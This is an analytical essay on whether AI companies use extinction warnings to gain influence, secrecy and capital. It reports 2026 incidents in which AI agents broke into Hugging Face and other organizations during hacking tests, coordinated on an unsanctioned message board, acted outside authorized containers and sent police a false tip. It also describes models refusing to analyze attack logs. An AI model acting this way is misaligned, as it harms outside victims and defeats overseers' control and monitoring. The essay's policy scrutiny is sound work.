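Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They were much more concerned about the immediate risks than the existential ones, and headlines about catastrophe did not change that. This is good evidence about how the public reacts to a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, or about legislatures, which can pass only a limited number of bills.

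O'Sullivan looks at what governments did. President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned civil rights, labor and discrimination, but put its strongest requirements on developers of models above a compute threshold. Britain set up a taskforce centered on extreme risks. This suggests that fear of future systems influenced policy. But the American requirements applied to large developers, including some whose leaders had given the warnings, so even if policymakers were distracted from present harms, those companies still took on new duties. The European Union's AI Act covers both present harms and the risks of the most capable general models, which suggests that legislators can deal with both.

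### Does talk of extinction cause corporate influence?

Swoboda and colleagues tested the critics' claims by reconstructing them as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to focus on future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of present AI. For each effect, the researchers asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

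Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. But the researchers found no evidence that warnings had caused this. They thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted the money and alarmed people. Similarly, they attributed executives' prominence to the power and resources those executives already had.

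They found little sign that companies consistently steered discussion toward the future. In 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate results from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. That year whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about danger would have had little reason to use such agreements. Among politicians, Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and other present problems in the same month that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

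The researchers also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They acknowledge some tradeoffs but conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

Their most useful point is about causes. Seeing that a company warned of extinction and then became richer is much easier than showing that it would have been poorer if it had kept quiet. But even if ChatGPT explains most of the rise in funding, warnings could still have influenced some investors. A rich company's warning also gets attention that a poor company's would not, and that attention may add to the rich company's influence.

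Most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Company leaders have since talked much more openly about future danger, so the finding about how they frame public discussion needs retesting. The analysis is also about distraction, but a warning could help a company keep out competitors without distracting anybody. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

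### Is the warning a business strategy?

Some critics go further and say that companies use the warning deliberately. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who writes for the European nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with American cigarette companies, whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He says AI executives have a new tactic, which is to talk about enormous future dangers so that present ones look small, and to argue that only they can control what they have made. He thinks they are more likely to have seen the power of the story and used it than to have agreed on a plan in secret.

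His main evidence is a sequence of events. European Commission documents from 2021 listed proven risks of AI and did not mention the collapse of society. In 2023 executives began warning of extinction, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated their words and praised the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The order of events fits the charge, but ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave officials a separate reason to reconsider AI.

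*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch, 2025) adds that long-term risks "don't threaten current business models or investor returns", because profits continue if AI stays under control and nobody is left to care about them if it doesn't. This argument holds for extinction itself but not for measures to prevent it, since a mandatory pause or a long safety test before each release would cost a developer a great deal of money.

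The AI Now Institute thinks that warnings and promises both advertise AI, because an AI that could destroy the world must be very capable. The institute also thinks that this image of AI is false, since real systems are flawed. That second argument has weakened because, as Buterin notes, AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Warnings can still work as advertising, though, because even a true claim about a product's power can help to sell it.

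Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, suggests an economic motive for such warnings. Customers can easily switch between chatbots, so each company must keep spending to stay ahead, and none can simply collect its profits. An agreement to stop competing would solve this problem but would violate antitrust law, unless the government permitted it out of fear of superintelligence. Writers on the right make similar charges. Coulter (2026) wrote *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* for *The American Conservative*, and the libertarian magazine *Reason*, in *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), blamed fear of superintelligence for making AI "less transparent and more consolidated".

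*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replies that all these stories are "clearly false". It first points to experts who don't work for the big companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave people permanently and severely disempowered. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people full-time. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, which he accused of "gambling with our lives".

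This is strong evidence that the industry did not invent the fear. But a company can exploit a worry that independent scientists share, just as the bootleggers relied on the Baptists' sincerity. Several of the people Alexander cites also want the companies to stop, so their concern does not imply support for what the companies ask for.

Alexander's second argument is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared an arms race and hoped the organizations building AI would cooperate. A policy adviser he hired that year proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body.

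This makes it very hard to believe that Amodei made up his fear, or his interest in coordination, to protect Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about what he wants now, since someone with a sincere, long-held belief may still choose the remedy that suits his company. There is also a selection effect, because the people who feared superintelligence in 2013 and now run AI companies are those who found a way to reconcile that fear with building it.

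Finally, Alexander says that as a corporate plot the warnings would be "incredibly dumb". Swoboda and colleagues also think the strategy would be risky, because frightened politicians may regulate more. The plan in Doctorow's theory could fail too. He says that Chinese models which anyone can run on modest computers are only four months behind, so a pact among American companies would not protect them from competition unless the government also kept those models out. Still, companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and a warning that would fail to attract customers might win one particular exemption. These objections make a coordinated plot unlikely, but the kind of opportunism Kayser-Bril describes needs much less planning.

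People who dismiss the danger have interests as well. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to keep AI unregulated promote the claim that AI safety is a covert influence campaign. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried about extinction and runs a $3 billion AI company. Rejecting every view that someone profits from would leave few views to consider.

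### What motive can and cannot settle

A warning can concentrate power even when it is sincere. If Amodei and every researcher in the 2024 survey honestly supported a safety rule that cost each developer $50 million a year, the startup earning $100 million would still have to spend half its revenue on it. A warning that benefits the person giving it can also be true. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from telling a landlord that the wiring is dangerous, but the wiring may be dangerous anyway, so the landlord should have an electrician check it.

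Motive matters more when no independent expert can check the warning. If a company says that secret tests show its model could escape control, outsiders have to decide how far to trust it, and what the company stands to gain is a reason for caution. A warning that costs the speaker money, as Kokotajlo's might have, deserves more trust than one that helps the speaker raise it. But motive only helps in judging whether the speaker believes the warning, and sincere people can be mistaken. Giving independent experts access to the model and the test results would do more to settle whether the warning is correct than arguing about the speaker's character.

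Motive is also a poor basis for granting power, because power lasts longer than motives. If a government exempts a company from a law because it trusts the chief executive, that person may leave, and a successor may not share the same fears. The government should grant only an exemption that it would let someone it trusted less hold.

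## Has the threat been used to justify secrecy?

A company that calls its technology dangerous can cite that danger as a reason to keep outsiders away from it. Such secrecy seldom breaks a rule, so the evidence is in the reasons companies give and whether those reasons fit what they withhold.

### From OpenAI's founding to GPT-4

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that planned to share its research. Less than a month later, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to three other founders, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, about the danger of sharing too much. He argued that if AI suddenly began to improve very fast, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. Sutskever thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and that it was "totally OK to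 not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", according to emails published by OpenAI (2024). In a longer version of Sutskever's email printed by VentureBeat, he added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes".

OpenAI had no product to protect at the time, so the founders probably did not invent the danger as cover for commercial secrecy. But they discussed it in private emails, while the company's name suggested openness. OpenAI published the emails eight years later to answer a lawsuit by Musk, and it chose which ones to include.

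In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version and its training data. The company was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, not extinction. It released larger versions in stages, let researchers at several universities study the full model, and published that model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Alexander describes Amodei as constantly insisting, during his years at OpenAI, that its work was too dangerous to release. The fear may have been exaggerated, but OpenAI gave its reason for withholding the full model and released it within nine months.

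OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The company cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. Either reason would have justified the same omissions, and a company with no opinion about AGI would also hide its methods from competitors. OpenAI was less secretive about what the model could do, and let outside testers look for dangerous abilities in early versions.

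### What companies withhold in 2026

The leading companies now have models that the public cannot use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that it considered too powerful to release widely and securely. Officials were then debating what to do about models that find flaws in computer security. In July, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and another of its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI (2026) then "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted [the prototype] from research access".

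Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess how its models could cause a catastrophe, but it redacts some passages. In the February 2026 report, it redacted a whole appendix, including the title. For the April report on an early version of Mythos, Anthropic showed the hidden text to technical employees and planned to show it to some external reviewers, and it asked both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a check on the redactions, but Anthropic runs it, and neither group can order the company to publish the hidden text.

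| Case | What the company withheld | From whom | Reason it gave | Who outside could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full model, training data | The public, for nine months | Misuse, such as fake news | Some university researchers |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Size, hardware, data, training method | The public and competitors | Competition and safety | Testers could use early versions |
| Mythos, April 2026 | The model | The general public | Too powerful to release widely and securely | A British government institute tested a later version |
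| Anthropic's risk reports, 2026 | Some passages and an appendix | The public | A judgment about public benefit | Some external reviewers |
| OpenAI's prototype, July 2026 | The model | The public and most researchers, including OpenAI's own | Its part in the Hugging Face incident | Investigators saw its records but could not run it |
| Anthropic's test transcripts, July 2026 | Most records of three break-ins | The public and a member of Congress who asked | Protecting the affected organizations | METR, an independent evaluator, by agreement |

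Only some of these reasons concern extinction. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly cited hacking or other misuse, which can do great damage without threatening humanity. The companies therefore justify much of their secrecy with ordinary security arguments, and it would probably continue if everyone stopped talking about AGI.

Customers have also objected to secrecy about safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course in June 2026 after a backlash over undisclosed limits on its Claude Fable 5 model. The company said most coding and machine-learning work was unaffected. A customer who doesn't know about a limit cannot tell a weak model from a restricted one, and cannot complain that the limit is too broad.

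Keeping a model from the public does not guarantee that only the right people use it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors used the early version of Mythos outside their assigned work. They had access for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April, cut off access within 90 minutes, and publicly disclosed the incident in its August risk report. In the same report, it corrected an earlier risk rating of "very low". Even a redacted report can therefore contain facts that embarrass the company.

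### Three kinds of secrecy

A company that says "we cannot publish this because AI is dangerous" could be withholding dangerous technical detail, model weights, or evidence about its own conduct, and the argument applies differently to each.

Dangerous technical detail is information that someone could use to cause harm, such as a working method for breaking into a common kind of server or making a pathogen spread more easily. Publishing it gives any reader the means to cause that harm. The case for withholding it is strong if it is not already available elsewhere, and weaker once defenders have fixed the flaw it exploits.

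Weights are different because a person who copies them gets the whole model, including abilities nobody has discovered yet, and can remove its safeguards. The company can't recall the copy. The risk of theft is a reason to guard the weights, but it doesn't justify refusing all scrutiny of the model, because a company can keep the weights secure and still let outsiders query the model or let an inspector test it on the company's own computers.

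Evidence about a company's conduct includes when a model misbehaved, which employees noticed, when they told the victims and whether the company kept its promises. A criminal learns very little about hacking from the fact that a company took a week to notice an intrusion, and withholding that fact usually benefits the company most. The greater the danger, the more the public needs to know how carefully the company handles it. The risk of extinction is therefore a reason to disclose this evidence, even though it is also a reason to keep a recipe for a weapon secret.

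Dangerous, private and embarrassing information often appears in the same document. A log of an intrusion may show how the attack worked, name the victim and reveal that the company's monitoring failed. A full description of the monitoring could also help an attacker, or a later model, avoid it. But an editor can remove the method and the victim's name and leave the dates, and an outside investigator can read the whole log in confidence. The company should have to explain why neither redaction nor confidential review would be enough.

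After Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, U.S. Representative Greg Casar complained in a letter to Amodei that the company had withheld the logs and failed to fully answer most of his questions (Casar, 2026). One question was how many times in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorized container, meaning the part of a computer system it was allowed to use. Disclosing that number would not expose a victim or teach anyone to hack. Anthropic had assured Casar that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents, but he replied that outsiders could not evaluate that claim without the logs.

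Anthropic had a better argument for keeping the logs private than for leaving the number out. It said it was protecting the affected organizations, and it had not yet managed to reach one of them when it announced the incidents. It had also promised METR access to all the transcripts. It may have been unable to count such events reliably, but if so, it could have told Casar that.

### The dispute over open models

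Supporters of restricting open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, argue that publishing the weights of a dangerous model is irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer or tighten the safeguards when it learns something new. Anthropic has tightened its safeguards for biology. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, the company said its older models needed only modest limits, aimed mostly at novices trying to recreate known bioweapons. For today's models "the evidence is no longer certain", so Anthropic now restricts many research questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses. It could not have added these limits to copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

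Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the best-known case against restriction in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. The essay responded to proposals that governments license the developers of the most capable models. Howard argued that if AI becomes enormously powerful, people with full access to a model will have far more power than people who can only send it questions through a company's website. A rule that limits full access to a few companies would therefore give them an advantage over everyone else, including governments, and make them a target for anyone who wanted to seize power. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and let many people study the models and build defenses.

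Howard and his opponents both expect powerful AI, but disagree about who is likely to misuse it and whether defenders can keep up. Openness looks better for software, because thousands of people can find and fix flaws. It looks worse for biology, where one person might release a pathogen and a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Howard's argument does not require every model to be open. A public body with full access to a closed model would reduce the company's advantage without giving the weights to everyone.

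The Hugging Face incident is evidence for Howard's side. When the company tried to analyze the records of the attack, two Anthropic models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that had no such restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders more access. That would help in a future attack, but OpenAI still decides who counts as a defender, and Hugging Face was not yet in the program when it needed help.

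The danger of an open model depends on what it adds to the search engines, hosted models and older open models that people already have. OpenAI researchers tried to measure this in 2025 in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, before the company released the weights of the model they tested. They trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. It still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and in biology it was at most slightly better than existing open models. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing it.

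That test was sensible, but the company that wanted to release the model ran it, and the result applies to a 2025 model. The answer also depends on what others have already published. Each release can add little danger beyond the last while the total grows a great deal. And if open Chinese models are now only about four months behind the American leaders, as Doctorow says, one company's decision to withhold its weights mostly delays the danger. Four months could be very valuable to people repairing software, but much less so to people trying to prevent a pandemic.

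### What companies have disclosed, and how late

When their own models misbehaved in 2026, companies published a lot about it, although often long after the event. If fear of AI mainly helped them keep secrets, we would expect them to have said as little as possible.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
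| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Claude models broke into three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27, though it could not reach one | July 30 |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organization | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |

Most of the delay came before the companies knew what had happened, which is a failure of monitoring rather than candor, though it still left the victims exposed. OpenAI's case is more complicated. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, so OpenAI was explaining an attack that was already public. Casar's letter also notes that, by OpenAI's own account, one of its teams had seen the agents communicating without authorization in late May, but nobody escalated it.

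OpenAI let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. People had previously believed one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the agents wanted the answers to their test. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

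OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent a total of six days at the company and took no payment. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But the agreement covered the agents' behavior, mostly from July 7 to 13. In a summary, Greenblatt writes that it excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were any good. Those are mostly questions about OpenAI's conduct. The investigators also could not run the prototype, although it accounted for most of the activity. Restricting access to a model that had just attacked another company is a reasonable precaution, but it also kept the most useful evidence from them.

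OpenAI answered some of the excluded questions itself. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged missing early signals and did not know about the breach for a week. OpenAI still left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Hugging Face had published a more technical account four weeks earlier.

Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three break-ins. The two victims it could reach had noticed nothing and might never have known without the announcement. The first search missed the January incident. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), employees came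 across the relevant records while preparing transcripts for an outside review by METR, and the company then scanned roughly 481 million more transcripts.

On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on less serious cases in which Claude had misused real websites. It did not name the organizations, both at their request and to avoid exposing flaws in their systems, but it notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, though detectives in Philadelphia had reason to disagree. In one of the cases, on July 18, a Claude model sent the city's police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that,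 according to the police, the company did not tell them for months.

Fear of AI can also lead governments to create bodies that publish what companies might prefer to keep quiet. Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce on extreme risks, had the access to test Mythos 5 and the freedom to announce what it found. On August 4 it reported that the model had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations. The model did so in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it was also disclosing its own failure.

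Elsewhere, outsiders still depend on the company's permission and on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out but did not give details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Confidentiality rules have legitimate uses, and the researchers may have broken them. But the company wrote the rules, decided they had been broken and kept the details private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was protecting dangerous information or its own interests.

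## Has the threat been used to justify concentrating capital?

Very few companies can afford to train the most capable AI models. Some of them have used the danger of AGI to explain why they, in particular, should have the money. Their "safe hands" argument extends the case for building AGI first:

1. AGI is coming whether or not we build it.
2. Whoever leads in building it will shape how it turns out.
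3. We are more careful than our rivals.
4. Leading takes an enormous amount of capital.
5. So we should raise that capital.

Raising money breaks no rule, so the warning matters here only if it attracts money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere or persuades people to tolerate a few companies having so much.

### From OpenAI's charter to its share structure

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence AGI's effect on society, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. It expected to need "substantial resources". But it also promised to avoid uses of AGI that would "unduly concentrate power". If a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping, though OpenAI would decide whether the project was careful enough.

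The founders were also afraid of losing to Google. In a December 2018 email that OpenAI later published, Musk wrote that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google and its subsidiary DeepMind without a dramatic change, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss Altman. Nearly all the employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman was back within five days.

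By December 2024 OpenAI wanted a more conventional structure because, it said, investors would supply such large sums only in return for ordinary shares. Any company with an expensive product could have given that reason. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could have sued to stop the change, but in October 2025 they accepted a version that left the nonprofit in control. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit received about 26% of it, and the new structure removed the limit on investors' returns. The officials applied ordinary charity law, so the change was not an extraordinary measure either.

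### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He explained the company's strategy more fully two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "race to the top" in which a successful company shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, and rivals copy them to avoid losing staff and customers. He denies that the phrase means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". When people accept a job at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

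Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that follows it therefore has a reason to seek the lead and raise the capital to get there, even though its progress leaves everyone less time to prepare. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy has worked overall.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before selling shares to the public, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

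Public shareholders therefore supply money but get little control. This protects founders whether or not they want to give up profit for safety. Founders can also keep control without warning about extinction. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta through special shares, which Meta did not justify by citing a threat to humanity.

### How much the companies have raised

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic reportedly prices IPO at $83 a share, above its range* (Technopolis News, 2026). Figures from PitchBook (2026), which tracks private investment, imply that OpenAI was worth about $852 billion in June.

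Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first public sale of shares. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, set the previous record of $75 billion in June. The offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The shares rose to about $97 by the close of the first day of trading, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports a lower valuation, apparently because the $1.5 trillion figure includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

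By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion. But it had promised to spend about $750 billion on computing according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, or roughly $800 billion according to Mowshowitz. Few people would dispute the premise that leading takes enormous capital, but the other premises are harder to defend.

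### Is AGI coming anyway?

Any single company can plausibly claim that AGI would arrive without it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would continue. But each of them can make the same claim, and if they all act on it, they create the race that each thinks it can't stop. Even if AGI is inevitable, a company that brings it forward by a year gives people working on safety one year less.

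The argument has also increased the number of AGI developers. Musk helped start OpenAI because he did not trust Google with AGI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Sutskever left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. Each group expected to be more careful than the company it was reacting to.

Many experts see this competition as a danger in itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave a 16.6% chance that competition among developers or states would lead to a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts also ranked the centralization of power among the five most severe risks.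 These results are averages of opinions, but they suggest that a company raising money to make AGI safer should subtract what it adds to both dangers from the safety benefit it claims.

### Does the leader shape the technology?

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety conditions for training and releasing stronger models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. The similarity suggests a race to the top, though Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that it could also come from the regulatory pressure all three companies faced.

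Careless companies can also influence careful ones. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax some of its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. A narrow lead also gives a company less control than the argument suggests. If open Chinese models are four months behind, as Doctorow says, the leader can choose how its own model behaves, but four months later others could have a comparable model and make it behave differently.

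### Is the company more careful than its rivals?

Companies differ in how careful they are. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, while OpenAI did best on risk assessment. But even a good rank can mean little, since Anthropic came first in the summer 2025 edition with a C+.

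Some of Anthropic's limits have cost it money. Dubach describes how it refused to relax its restrictions on military use, which led to a contract dispute and a court fight with the government. This refusal is better evidence of care than a published principle, because a company that cared only about revenue would probably have given in.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would now pause only if it was at the frontier and saw a material risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's reason was that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

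That reasoning may be correct, but it makes a company's caution depend on its competitors. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them again. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute accused Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

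Two researchers who left Anthropic in 2026 described similar pressure. Mrinank Sharma wrote that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that each cared more about beating the other, and global competitors, than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). People who resign in protest are not typical employees, but Coxon could at least compare the two companies from experience.

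Capital adds to the pressure because a company that raises hundreds of billions of dollars to afford caution may find that it has made caution much more expensive. Mills notes that some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing some obligations could trigger defaults on others. If Anthropic stopped selling a model for six months because it seemed dangerous, it would still owe the minimum payments.

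### The November 2026 statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a broad coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, MIRI head Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI developed as fast as possible. The signers object that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff and gain power.

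*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage. They also accused the company of dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing supports the charge about investors. He finds that self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The charge about pausing is also accurate, although Anthropic would call the change realistic.

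But the safe hands argument requires only that Anthropic be safer than its rivals, and the signers don't deny that. Anthropic could be the most careful developer and still not be safe. The argument might then justify choosing Anthropic over xAI, but it would not justify trusting Anthropic with AGI. Some of the signers also run AI companies, so they have interests of their own.

In the November essay, Amodei answers this kind of criticism by writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He still considers a pause in development infeasible and undesirable. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), he announced on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced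 models so that safety and security could keep up.

The pause is evidence of caution because it could cost Anthropic sales. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei has separately proposed speed limits on that process. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already concluded that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but that he was "not worried enough to delay going public", a criticism that is harder to rebut.

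### Would the money have come without the warning?

If warnings about extinction attracted capital, companies that dismissed the danger should have had more trouble getting it.

| Company | What its leaders have said about the danger | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei warns of it often | $81.3 billion from its November 2026 listing |
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Worth about $852 billion in June 2026 |
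| xAI | Musk has warned of it for more than a decade | $20 billion from investors in January 2026 |
| Meta | LeCun, its chief AI scientist until 2025, dismissed it | Planned in January 2026 to invest $115–135 billion that year |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, its longtime chief executive, criticized the warnings | First company worth $5 trillion, in October 2025 |

The amounts measure different things, so they can't be ranked, but Meta and Nvidia show that a company doesn't need to warn of extinction to command enormous sums. They are imperfect comparisons because neither had to persuade investors to fund a risky new developer. Meta can pay for much of its AI from advertising, and Nvidia sells chips to all the competing developers. xAI did need such investors, but Musk's warnings make it a poor example of a company that ignores the danger. Its failing grade still suggests that investors weren't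 backing it for its caution.

Two startups make a closer comparison, because former OpenAI leaders founded both and neither had a product when it raised its money. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, promised to build nothing except a safe superintelligence. It raised $2 billion in the spring of 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, talked mostly about making AI easier to understand and customize. It raised $2 billion that summer at a valuation of $12 billion. Investors didn't need a warning about superintelligence to back a famous founder. The warning might explain part of the gap in valuation, but so might Sutskever's scientific reputation.

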